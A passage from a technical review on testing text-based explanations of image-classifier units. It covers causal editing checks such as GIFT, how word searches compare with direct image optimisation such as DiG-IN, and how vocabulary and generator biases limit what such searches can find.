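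MILAN's score shows how the test depends on the generator. Its descriptions are often abstract, such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", and Kopf and colleagues note that a text-to-image model has trouble drawing these. A correct description of an early unit may therefore fail the test. They reply that an explanation should be understandable to people. This reply is reasonable for "similar patterns", which is hardly an explanation, but less so for "white areas", which anyone can understand.

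CoSy tests whether images made from the words activate the unit more than control images do, which is more informative than the activation alone. But it doesn't test whether the words name what causes the activation. For a unit that responds to all dogs, "poodle" would get an excellent score, because every poodle image activates the unit more than most photographs do. For a unit that responds to snow, "dog sled" might score just as well. Zaigrajew and colleagues use CoSy to evaluate LINE and point out that the two methods create images in much the same way. The same would be true if CoSy were used to evaluate DEXTER. If a generator always puts snow under a husky, "husky" will score well in both the search and the test even if the unit responds only to the snow.

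### Adding and removing a feature

Testing whether the named feature is the cause requires changing only that feature in the image. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) does this as the final check in a method that starts from existing images. The method first alters each image just enough to change the classifier's answer. A captioning model then describes what changed, and a language model uses patterns in these descriptions to propose general rules, such as "class 1 implies the presence of a red object".

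These rules may be wrong, because both language models can introduce errors, so GIFT tests them in two stages. In the first, a model that answers questions about images determines whether the feature $c$ is present in each image. GIFT then computes

$$\mathrm{DI}(c, y) = \frac{I(c; y)}{H(c)}$$

where $I(c; y)$ is the mutual information between the feature and the classifier's answer $y$, and $H(c)$ is the entropy of the feature. The result is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that disappears once the answer is known. This is only a correlation, but it is cheap to compute and eliminates many bad candidates.

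In the second stage, an image-editing model adds the feature to images without it and removes it from images that have it. The causal concept effect is

$$\mathrm{CaCE} = \frac{1}{|X|}\left|\sum_{x \in X}\big(M(x_{\text{with}}) - M(x_{\text{without}})\big)\right|$$

where $X$ is the set of images and $M$ is 1 if the classifier gives the target class and 0 otherwise. One of the two versions of each image is the original and the other is the edited one. As an invented example, suppose 50 photographs show water and 50 don't. Removing the water turns 20 "snorkel" answers into something else, and adding water creates 10 new ones. The effect is then 30/100, or 30%.

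Reporting the effects of removing and adding a feature separately is more informative than reporting only their average. Zablocki and colleagues give the example of a classifier that looks for red metal objects. Removing red objects changes its answer, but adding a red object that isn't metal does not. The two separate figures show that red is necessary but not sufficient, while the average would only show that "red object" has some effect. The average can also hide effects that cancel out, since the absolute value is taken after they are summed.

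A correct explanation can still have a low measured causal effect. Zablocki and colleagues trained networks to detect a simple property in computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. GIFT found the right rule for a ResNet trained to detect metal objects, but the rule's measured effect was only 24%, compared with 71% for purple objects. Perhaps the editing model is worse at changing materials than colours. Because a low effect may reflect a failed edit, researchers should look at the edited images before rejecting a hypothesis.

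Testing an explanation by editing an image also works only if the rest of the image stays much the same. This is plausible for a red ball on a grey floor. But to remove the sea from a photograph of a diver, an editing model has to replace most of the picture, and any change in the classifier's output could come from the replacement.

GIFT needs images and a differentiable classifier, so it can't replace UNBOX for a commercial service. But its final check uses only the classifier's answers, so an auditor could take "water" from UNBOX, edit some photographs, and run the check through the service's interface. Zablocki and colleagues also applied GIFT to celebrity faces and driving scenes, and in one driving model a car in the left lane could lead to the answer "cannot turn right". Interventions are especially useful for findings like this because many things in a traffic scene tend to occur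 together.

An alternative that takes less compute is to measure a text's influence inside the classifier. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) describes FaithTrace, which uses a vision-language model to connect texts with the classifier's features. It then measures each text's influence on the prediction with a directional derivative, the rate at which a score changes for a small step in a given direction. This is closer to the cause of the prediction than the similarity between words and a class name, and it needs no image editing. However, the effect of a small step may differ from the effect of removing the feature completely, and the result depends on whether the direction corresponds to the text. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2026) describes a related method, TEXTER, which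 first isolates the features that matter most for a decision, then looks for words to describe them. Both methods need access to the inside of the classifier.

### A test sequence for one explanation

Suppose a search returns "water" for the class "snorkel". An auditor could test this in four steps, starting with the cheapest.

The first test is to repeat the search with several random seeds and generate 100 new images from each final prompt. If only one search in five returns anything related to water, that explanation may still be right, but the other searches may have found something more important. With 100 images, an activation score near 40 has a standard error of about five points, so differences of a few points between prompts could be due to chance.

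Next, the auditor gives the same words to a generator from a different developer, such as FLUX if the first was Stable Diffusion. If the score falls from, say, 40 to 5, the first generator was probably adding something that the words don't mention. A similar score is reassuring but not conclusive, because both generators were trained on captioned pictures and may both tend to put divers in the sea.

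The third step is to vary the water and the snorkel separately. This takes four prompts, and a person has to check that the images show what the prompts ask for, since generators often ignore requests to leave something out. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | In the sea | On a wooden table |
|---|---|---|
| Snorkel visible | 80% | 20% |
| No snorkel | 40% | 0% |

Here, the classifier answers "snorkel" for 40% of the images that show the sea without a snorkel, and moving the snorkel from the sea to a table lowers the rate of that answer by 60 percentage points. The classifier uses both the snorkel and the water, but depends heavily on the water. If the top row were 80% and 75% and the bottom row 5% and 0%, the classifier would be recognizing the snorkel, and "water" would be a poor explanation even if the search had found a few sea pictures with high scores.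 The auditor should also try a second background, such as a beach towel, in case tables are unusual in some way.

Finally, the auditor repeats the third step with real photographs, chosen before anyone sees the classifier's answers. Sixteen photographs, the number that Metzen and colleagues collected for their minivans, are enough to notice a large effect but not to measure it. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 20% from one of 40% takes about 80 photographs per group. The source of the photographs also matters, because pictures of snorkels on tables often come from online shops, with plain backgrounds and even lighting, while pictures of snorkels in the sea come from holidays. Taking new photographs of the same few snorkels in both places would avoid this problem, and would probably take an afternoon for a single class.

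## How language limits and biases what is found

A search that can adjust only words may miss features that are hard to name, and the models that supply and interpret the words may bias the search towards some features over others. Testing can rule out an explanation such as "water", but it can't reveal features that the search missed.

### Nested search spaces

Suppose that several searches use the same generator, with the same sampling rule and the same number of denoising steps. They differ only in what they adjust:

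- **Real words:** each position in the prompt holds a vector from the text encoder's table.
- **Soft prompt:** each position can hold any vector.
- **Conditioning:** the search sets the encoder's output directly, with separate values for every denoising step.
- **Conditioning and noise:** the search also chooses the noise latent.
- **Pixels:** the search sets the picture directly, without the generator.

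Each space contains the one before it. A word's vector is one of the vectors that a soft prompt can use. The encoder's output for a soft prompt is one possible conditioning, with the same values at every step. Every picture from the generator is also a possible arrangement of pixels. The best reachable activation can therefore only stay the same or rise from one space to the next:

$$\max_{t \in \text{words}} \mathbb{E}_z[\phi(G(t,z))] \le \max_{t \in \text{vectors}} \mathbb{E}_z[\phi(G(t,z))] \le \max_{C} \mathbb{E}_z[\phi(G(C,z))] \le \max_{C,z} \phi(G(C,z)) \le \max_x \phi(x)$$

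Here $\phi$ is the response of the chosen unit, $C$ is the conditioning for all steps, $z$ is the noise latent and $x$ is any picture. The step from the third term to the fourth holds because the best single noise latent gives a response at least as high as the average over all noise latents.

This argument does not imply that the pictures will be natural or easy to name. A larger space contains better images of a real feature, but also more images that activate the unit without resembling anything.

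Suppose the best six-word prompt reaches an average activation of 4, and the best choice of conditioning and noise reaches 9. Part of the gap may come from visual detail that the words can't express, part from a lucky noise latent, and the rest from a pattern that only the classifier responds to. Generating 1,000 images from the six words and keeping the one with the highest activation would show how much a lucky latent can contribute.

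The inequalities also concern the best reachable values, which a search may not find. In the SD-NAE experiments, for example, adjusting a word's vector succeeded more often within 20 steps than adjusting the encoder's output, although the space of encoder outputs is larger. The ranking doesn't apply directly to the published systems, because they use different generators and numbers of denoising steps.

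### How DiG-IN searches without a prompt

DiG-IN adjusts the conditioning and the noise latent, along with a third input called the null-text. At each denoising step, Stable Diffusion makes one noise estimate with the prompt's conditioning and another with the null-text, which is normally the encoding of an empty prompt. It then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon}_s = \epsilon(C_s) + w\,[\epsilon(C_s) - \epsilon(\varnothing_s)]$$

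Here $C_s$ is the conditioning at step $s$, $\varnothing_s$ is the null-text and $w$ is the guidance strength, which is 3 in DiG-IN. Changing the null-text changes what the generator moves away from.

Augustin and colleagues start with a random latent and an ordinary prompt. They copy the prompt's encoding and the null-text to every denoising step, then use gradient descent to change each copy separately. When they compare two classifiers, they use 25 denoising steps and only 15 steps of gradient descent.

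With the usual padding of prompts to 77 positions, DiG-IN's conditioning and null-text have 2 × 25 × 77 × 768 adjustable numbers, or about 3 million. A pixel search over a 512 by 512 picture adjusts only about 790,000, but DiG-IN can reach only pictures that the generator can produce. Its pictures look natural because of the generator and the starting point, and the number of parameters has little effect.

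The generator doesn't remove all misleading patterns. Augustin and colleagues also cut 16 random crops from each picture, add noise to them and average the loss over the results. They found that this led to more meaningful changes. When they wanted to turn a house finch into a goldfinch, the classifier's gradient was noisy and spread over the picture without the crops, but concentrated on the bird with them.

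### What DiG-IN found

One experiment examined a unit that Salient ImageNet labels as spurious for "fiddler crab". The search started from a real photograph of a crab and raised the unit's activation while keeping the crab the same. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\max_x\ \phi_n(x) - w_{\text{px}}\,\lVert S \odot (x - \hat{x}) \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the original photograph, $S$ is 1 inside the crab's outline and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The full objective adds a similar penalty in the generator's compressed space.

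Raising the activation made the sand around the crab more prominent, and lowering it removed the sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly, even though the crab itself hardly changed. For "prairie chicken", the same procedure added or removed dry grass. This evidence is fairly direct because the procedure adds and removes the feature in a single photograph.

The pixel-level feature attacks from Salient ImageNet reached higher activations on the same units, as expected from the nesting argument. But the resulting images were worse explanations, because they mostly showed artificial patterns and tended to lower the classifier's confidence in the class.

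The team also used heatmaps to measure where the activation came from in eight units. For the four units with spurious labels, 77% to 86% of the heatmap lay outside the object, compared with 31% to 50% for the four with core labels. The penalty on changing the object raises both figures, because the search has to increase the activation mainly through the background. The two groups are still clearly separate, but eight units are too few to estimate an error rate.

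A related search started from pictures of a fireboat and an alligator and maximized a combination of units that contributes to "great white shark". The water surface changed, and the classifier labeled the pictures "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no shark had appeared. "Water" would be an incomplete explanation, because the original pictures presumably showed water too. The new label depended on how the surface looked, which is harder to describe in a prompt.

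DiG-IN can also search for images on which two classifiers $f$ and $g$ disagree, by maximizing $p_f(y \mid x) - p_g(y \mid x)$ for a class $y$. Augustin and colleagues used this to compare a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet with zero-shot CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with the text of each class name. CLIP classified waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". It also classified the words "space bar" in front of a starry background as "space bar", the key on a keyboard.

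They then searched LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned pictures from the web, and found real pictures that produced the same errors. The search supported some findings better than others. Queries for arch bridges and for spoons on wooden tables returned many confirming pictures, but the query for a bar in space returned few suitable ones. Some real waffles also gave the ConvNeXt high confidence in "waffle iron", so the two classifiers partly share that error. The bridge error also appears in ordinary test data, where CLIP labels 14% of the viaduct photographs in ImageNet's validation set "steel arch bridge".

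These errors are important, but they are weak evidence that a search needs to go beyond words. A search over single words could find "a waffle". The team also had to describe each error in words to look for real pictures, so this kind of check works only for features that have a name.

### Does DiG-IN avoid language?

The unit visualizations show more clearly what a single word misses. In one ImageNet network, four units each responded to a different kind of water, and none responded strongly to the pictures made for the other three. For two of these units, pictures from a prompt with the word "water" produced much lower activations than the best training photographs, while DiG-IN's pictures produced higher activations than those photographs. Other units responded to yellow leaves on the ground, withered leaves, or green leaves in bushes.

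However, the experiment compares an optimized picture with a prompt that nobody optimized. A longer prompt, such as "yellow leaves on the ground", might work much better than "leaf". The experiment shows that one obvious word isn't enough for these units, but showing that no phrase is enough would require a search over longer prompts.

DiG-IN's unit searches also begin with words. The initialization has three steps:

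1. CogAgent, a model that can describe pictures, lists the most important objects in the five training photographs that most activate the unit.
2. Stable Diffusion generates eight pictures for each object from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by its name.
3. The object with the highest mean activation supplies the starting conditioning.

The search can move away from its initial word, but it takes few steps and can get stuck near it. An object that CogAgent doesn't mention is therefore less likely to appear in the result. The searches for classifier disagreements start from the class name, and those that edit photographs start from a caption that a language model has extended.

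DiG-IN is therefore not a clean language-free comparison. Starting the same search from an empty prompt and from several unrelated ones would show how much the initial word matters. DiG-IN also aims to show only one thing that activates each unit, so the starting word may determine which of the unit's meanings it finds.

### The vocabulary and the template

A word search is limited most obviously by its vocabulary. DEXTER can use only tokens that BERT and CLIP share, which excludes many rare nouns. BERT splits an unfamiliar word into pieces, and DEXTER can't join two pieces into a word because its template puts "with" or "and" between the blanks.

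The template also restricts what the words can express together. "A picture of a … with … and …" suits a list of things, such as a dog with snow and trees, much better than properties and relations, such as an empty glass. DiG-IN found that the ConvNeXt classified empty wine glasses as "goblet", while another network classified them as "red wine". In DEXTER's template, the closest description might be "a picture of a glass with wine", which could easily produce an image of a full glass.

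UNBOX can write "an empty wine glass" because its prompts are free text. But its final list of single words would lose the combination.

### The language model's suggestions

Even a word in the vocabulary may have little chance of appearing. Suppose BERT initially gives "lawn" a probability of 1% in some blank and "lichen" a probability of 0.001%. If these probabilities stayed the same for 5,000 steps, the search would draw "lawn" about 50 times, but would have only a 5% chance of drawing "lichen" even once. DEXTER is less limited than this calculation suggests, because the gradient can raise a word's probability before the search has drawn it. Still, the search tries common words more often, and the auxiliary loss then reinforces whichever of them has worked.

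In UNBOX, the written instructions also bias the search towards concrete subjects. The critic starts with a stock sentence specifying a single, centred subject on a plain background with even lighting. If the search gets stuck, the critic's instructions are to try other concrete subjects and settings. This is sensible for finding objects, but the stock sentence steers the first attempts away from backgrounds and textures, which are often what an auditor wants to find. The instructions are easy to change, so running the search once with this sentence and once with a request for textures that fill the picture would show how much the sentence affects the results.

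### The text encoder

The generator also has to draw what the reader understands a word to mean. When Augustin and colleagues tried to turn another dog into a Clumber spaniel, Stable Diffusion did not associate "Clumber" with a dog breed and drew a person. DiG-IN's optimization restored the background but couldn't produce the right dog. Augustin and colleagues suspect that the word's encoding was too far from that of a suitable breed. In a prompt search, "Clumber" would get a low score even from a classifier that recognizes Clumber spaniels perfectly.

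The encoder may also misread a combination of familiar words. Zero-shot CLIP's mistake with "space bar" shows that a CLIP text encoder can treat the phrase as a mixture of "space" and "bar". Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a text encoder of the same family, so it may draw a similar mixture. This could partly explain why the plain prompt "A picture of a space bar" scored only 6 in DEXTER's experiments.

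Conversely, a phrase that means nothing to a reader can produce consistent pictures. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (Daras and Dimakis, 2022) reported that the image generator DALL-E 2 drew birds for the nonsense phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais". Others who tried such phrases got less consistent results, especially when they added words. One proposed explanation is that fragments of the phrase resemble the Latin names of bird families.

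This effect, whether or not "vocabulary" is the right word for it, is mainly a problem for methods such as PEZ that return fragments of words. An auditor who read such a prompt without looking at the images would not know that it produced birds. Prompts made of ordinary words are safer, but the Clumber example shows that their images need to be checked too.

### What the generator adds

A generator usually draws more than the prompt mentions. If most captioned pictures of snorkels show the sea, the prompt "a snorkel" will produce the sea as well, and the class score will reflect both.

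As an invented example, suppose that 95% of the images from the prompt "a snorkel" contain water. The classifier gives the class "snorkel" an average probability of 0.8 for any image with water, whether or not it shows a snorkel, and 0.1 for a dry snorkel. The prompt's average score is

$$0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.765$$

The classifier mostly recognizes water, even though this looks like good evidence that it recognizes snorkels. Averaging over more noise latents doesn't help, because nearly all of them produce images with water.

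The contrast prompt "a snorkel on a wooden table" reveals the mistake. If all of its images are dry, its score is 0.1. A generator may not obey completely, but an auditor can correct for this by counting the images with water. Suppose that 20% of the images from the new prompt still contain some. The score is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. The auditor doesn't know the values 0.8 and 0.1, but can recover them from the two prompts. If $a$ is the average score with water and $b$ is the average score without it, then

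$$0.95a + 0.05b = 0.765, \qquad 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.24$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $0.75(a-b) = 0.525$, so $a - b = 0.7$, and therefore $b = 0.1$ and $a = 0.8$. One prompt would not have been enough to determine both values. The calculation assumes that water is the only relevant difference between the two sets of images.

UNBOX can have this problem because it ranks each word by an image generated from that word alone. In the example, "snorkel" would score about as well as "water", and both could appear in the explanation. "Snorkel" would then count as a success if the explanation were compared with the class name.

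UNBOX's real finding for "snorkel" fits the example, as does a result from the cue test by Carnemolla and colleagues. The prompt "A picture of a snorkel mask" scored 41, and adding "young individuals and sharks" raised the score to 94. Sharks put the scene under water, and the classifier may have responded to that setting. But as with other cues in that test, the extra detail may only have helped the generator draw the object.

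Direct image optimization has the same limitation to some extent, because DiG-IN also uses Stable Diffusion. Augustin and colleagues warn that their method could miss a classifier's weakness if the generator can't produce the relevant images. Starting from a photograph and protecting the object, as in the fiddler crab experiment, reduces the problem because less of the image has to be new.

### Objects versus patterns in the user study

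In the user study by Carnemolla and colleagues, DEXTER's images matched a unit's meaning or context more often than its shape, colour or texture, while DiffExplainer's images did the opposite. We would expect this pattern if words favour nameable things.

The study's significance test assumes the answers are independent, but each worker gave 15 answers and each explanation received about ten. Answers from the same worker, or about the same image, probably resemble one another, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value indicates.

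The study also doesn't compare how strongly the two sets of images activate the units. Such a comparison could identify cases where DiffExplainer's pattern activates a unit more than DEXTER's object does. If photographs with the same pattern also activate the unit more, the pattern is a good candidate for a feature that words miss.

The difference may also come from DEXTER's limit of one word per unit and have little to do with language in general. A phrase such as "coarse grey fur" might have moved its results towards texture.

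### The "howler monkey" failure

Carnemolla and colleagues attribute a typical failure of their method, UNBOX, on the ImageNet class "howler monkey" to the limits of language. Many photographs of this class show dense foliage, with subtle combinations of texture and shape that are hard to express in words. The class score barely responded to changes in the prompt, and the search went back and forth without settling.

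Language is only one plausible cause. "Dense green foliage" is an ordinary phrase, and UNBOX did link "daisy" to background vegetation, so language would be the cause only if the classifier needs a particular kind of foliage.

UNBOX's feedback could be responsible instead. UNBOX reports an improvement only if the score exceeds its running average by more than 0.0001. Suppose that a prompt about foliage raises the probability of "howler monkey" from 0.00010 to 0.00018. UNBOX would report a flat trend to the critic, even though the probability rose by 80%. Measuring the trend in the logarithm of the probability would preserve this information and require almost no extra computation.

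The generator may also be unable to draw the features the classifier responds to. With DEXTER's generator and classifier, using the plain class name as the prompt scored zero for "howler monkey". UNBOX uses a newer generator and different classifiers, so this result is only weak evidence that it has the same problem.

An experiment with an accessible classifier could distinguish between these causes. It would run a direct search like DiG-IN's on "howler monkey", with the same generator as UNBOX. If this search also failed, the generator or the optimization would be the likely problem. If it succeeded, several people could describe the resulting images, and the generator could draw new ones from their descriptions. High classifier scores for the new images would mean that suitable words exist and UNBOX didn't find them. Low scores would suggest that the feature is lost when the images are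 put into words, provided the original images didn't score highly only because of a flaw in the classifier.

### Starting DEXTER from a wrong word

Carnemolla and colleagues also tested whether DEXTER's results reflect biases of BERT or Stable Diffusion rather than those of the classifier. They started the search with a misleading pseudo-label, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and ran it on the same 30 classes. The table shows mean activation scores.

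| Start | Spurious classes | Core classes | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 65.3 | 88.4 | 76.8 |
| Normal | 63.0 | 87.6 | 75.4 |

The wrong word did no measurable harm. They conclude that the classifier's feedback corrects biases from the other models.

The test doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because it changes only the starting point. Both searches use the same vocabulary, template, BERT model, text encoder and generator. If Stable Diffusion adds water to every image of a snorkel, it does so in both searches, and the two scores will agree however large the bias is.

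Even as a starting point, "lion" may have had only a brief effect. DEXTER's reference loss normally starts at infinity, so the first word the search draws replaces the initial pseudo-label. Unless the test also gave "lion" a finite reference loss, the word would have influenced the search for about one step.

The scores also don't show whether the two searches reached the same explanation, because searches that return different words can have similar activation scores. For "patio", the search with the wrong start went through words such as "restaurant", "school" and "pool", none of which the normal search had adopted. Comparing the final words of the two searches would be more informative.

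One could test the priors by replacing one component at a time, such as the image generator or the language model. Replacing BERT with another language model would show how much the choice of words depends on BERT.

### What the restriction to words gains

Restricting prompts to ordinary words hides some features, but it also removes many false ones. Six words from a vocabulary of 30,522 can carry at most $6 \times \log_2 30{,}522 \approx 89$ bits of information, while one soft vector of 768 16-bit numbers can carry up to 12,288. A search over six ordinary words therefore has little room to encode a pattern that activates the classifier for no visible reason. It can still exploit the classifier's weaknesses, but usually only those that a recognizable scene triggers.

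There is some evidence that restricting prompts to words helps filter out uninformative patterns. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, prompts made of real tokens transferred from CLIP to Stable Diffusion much better than soft prompts did. The pixel attacks on the fiddler crab unit, by contrast, reached high activations with patterns that explained little. Words are not the only possible filter, since DiG-IN reduces this risk by using a generator and averaging over noisy crops.

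Words also make a claim easier to test. An auditor who has the phrase "stone arch bridge" can collect photographs, ask a colleague to repeat the test and check a second classifier. An optimized picture of an unusual water surface gives no obvious search term. The auditor can still, for example, find photographs that look similar or change the surface in an existing one, but these tests take more work and leave more room for disagreement about what counts as similar.

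This is a good argument for trusting what a word search finds, if the finding passes the tests. It doesn't justify trusting a search that finds nothing, because the classifier may rely on something the search can't express. When the classifier's weights are available, it makes sense to also run a direct search and look at the cases where it scores much higher than the word search. If a person can describe the extra feature, the description can be added to the prompt and tested.

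### An experiment that would measure the bias

Measuring how much language biases a search requires a classifier whose shortcuts are known in advance, some of them easy to name and others not. Researchers could train one network on 40 classes and give each class its own misleading cue. Twenty cues would be nameable, such as a red umbrella or snow. The others would be visual properties without a good name, such as a particular fine-grained texture. The experiment would then have four stages:

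1. Ask people to describe each cue, generate images from their descriptions and measure the class score. A cue counts as unnameable only if these images fail to raise the score.
2. Check that the generator can reproduce photographs containing each cue. Otherwise, a failed search might reflect the generator's limits.
3. Test the classifier on real photographs with and without each cue, and keep pairs of nameable and unnameable cues with similar effects.
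4. Run every kind of search, from real words to pixels, with the same number of classifier queries and several random seeds. The searches that use a generator would all use the same one. People who don't know the cues would then compare each result with photographs of several cues and pick the one that matches.

The effect of searching with words can be measured by comparing how much recovery drops from nameable to unnameable cues in a word search and in a direct search. For example, if the word search recovered 80% of the nameable cues and 10% of the unnameable ones, while the direct search recovered 75% and 55%, the drops would be 70 and 20 points. The extra 50 points would come from searching with words.

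With 20 cues of each kind, a recovery rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, so the experiment could detect a 50-point difference but not a 10-point one.

The experiments on DiffExplainer, DEXTER, UNBOX and DiG-IN each cover only part of this design. The FairFace studies planted ethnicity and gender as cues, which are easy to name. The SD-NAE experiments compared several places to optimize within one generator, but they looked for misclassified images and had no planted cues. DiG-IN's best-known results are on classifiers whose shortcuts nobody knew beforehand, and its searches started from words. All the searches in this design would need to start from the same neutral prompt, since otherwise the search meant to work without words would begin with a hint.
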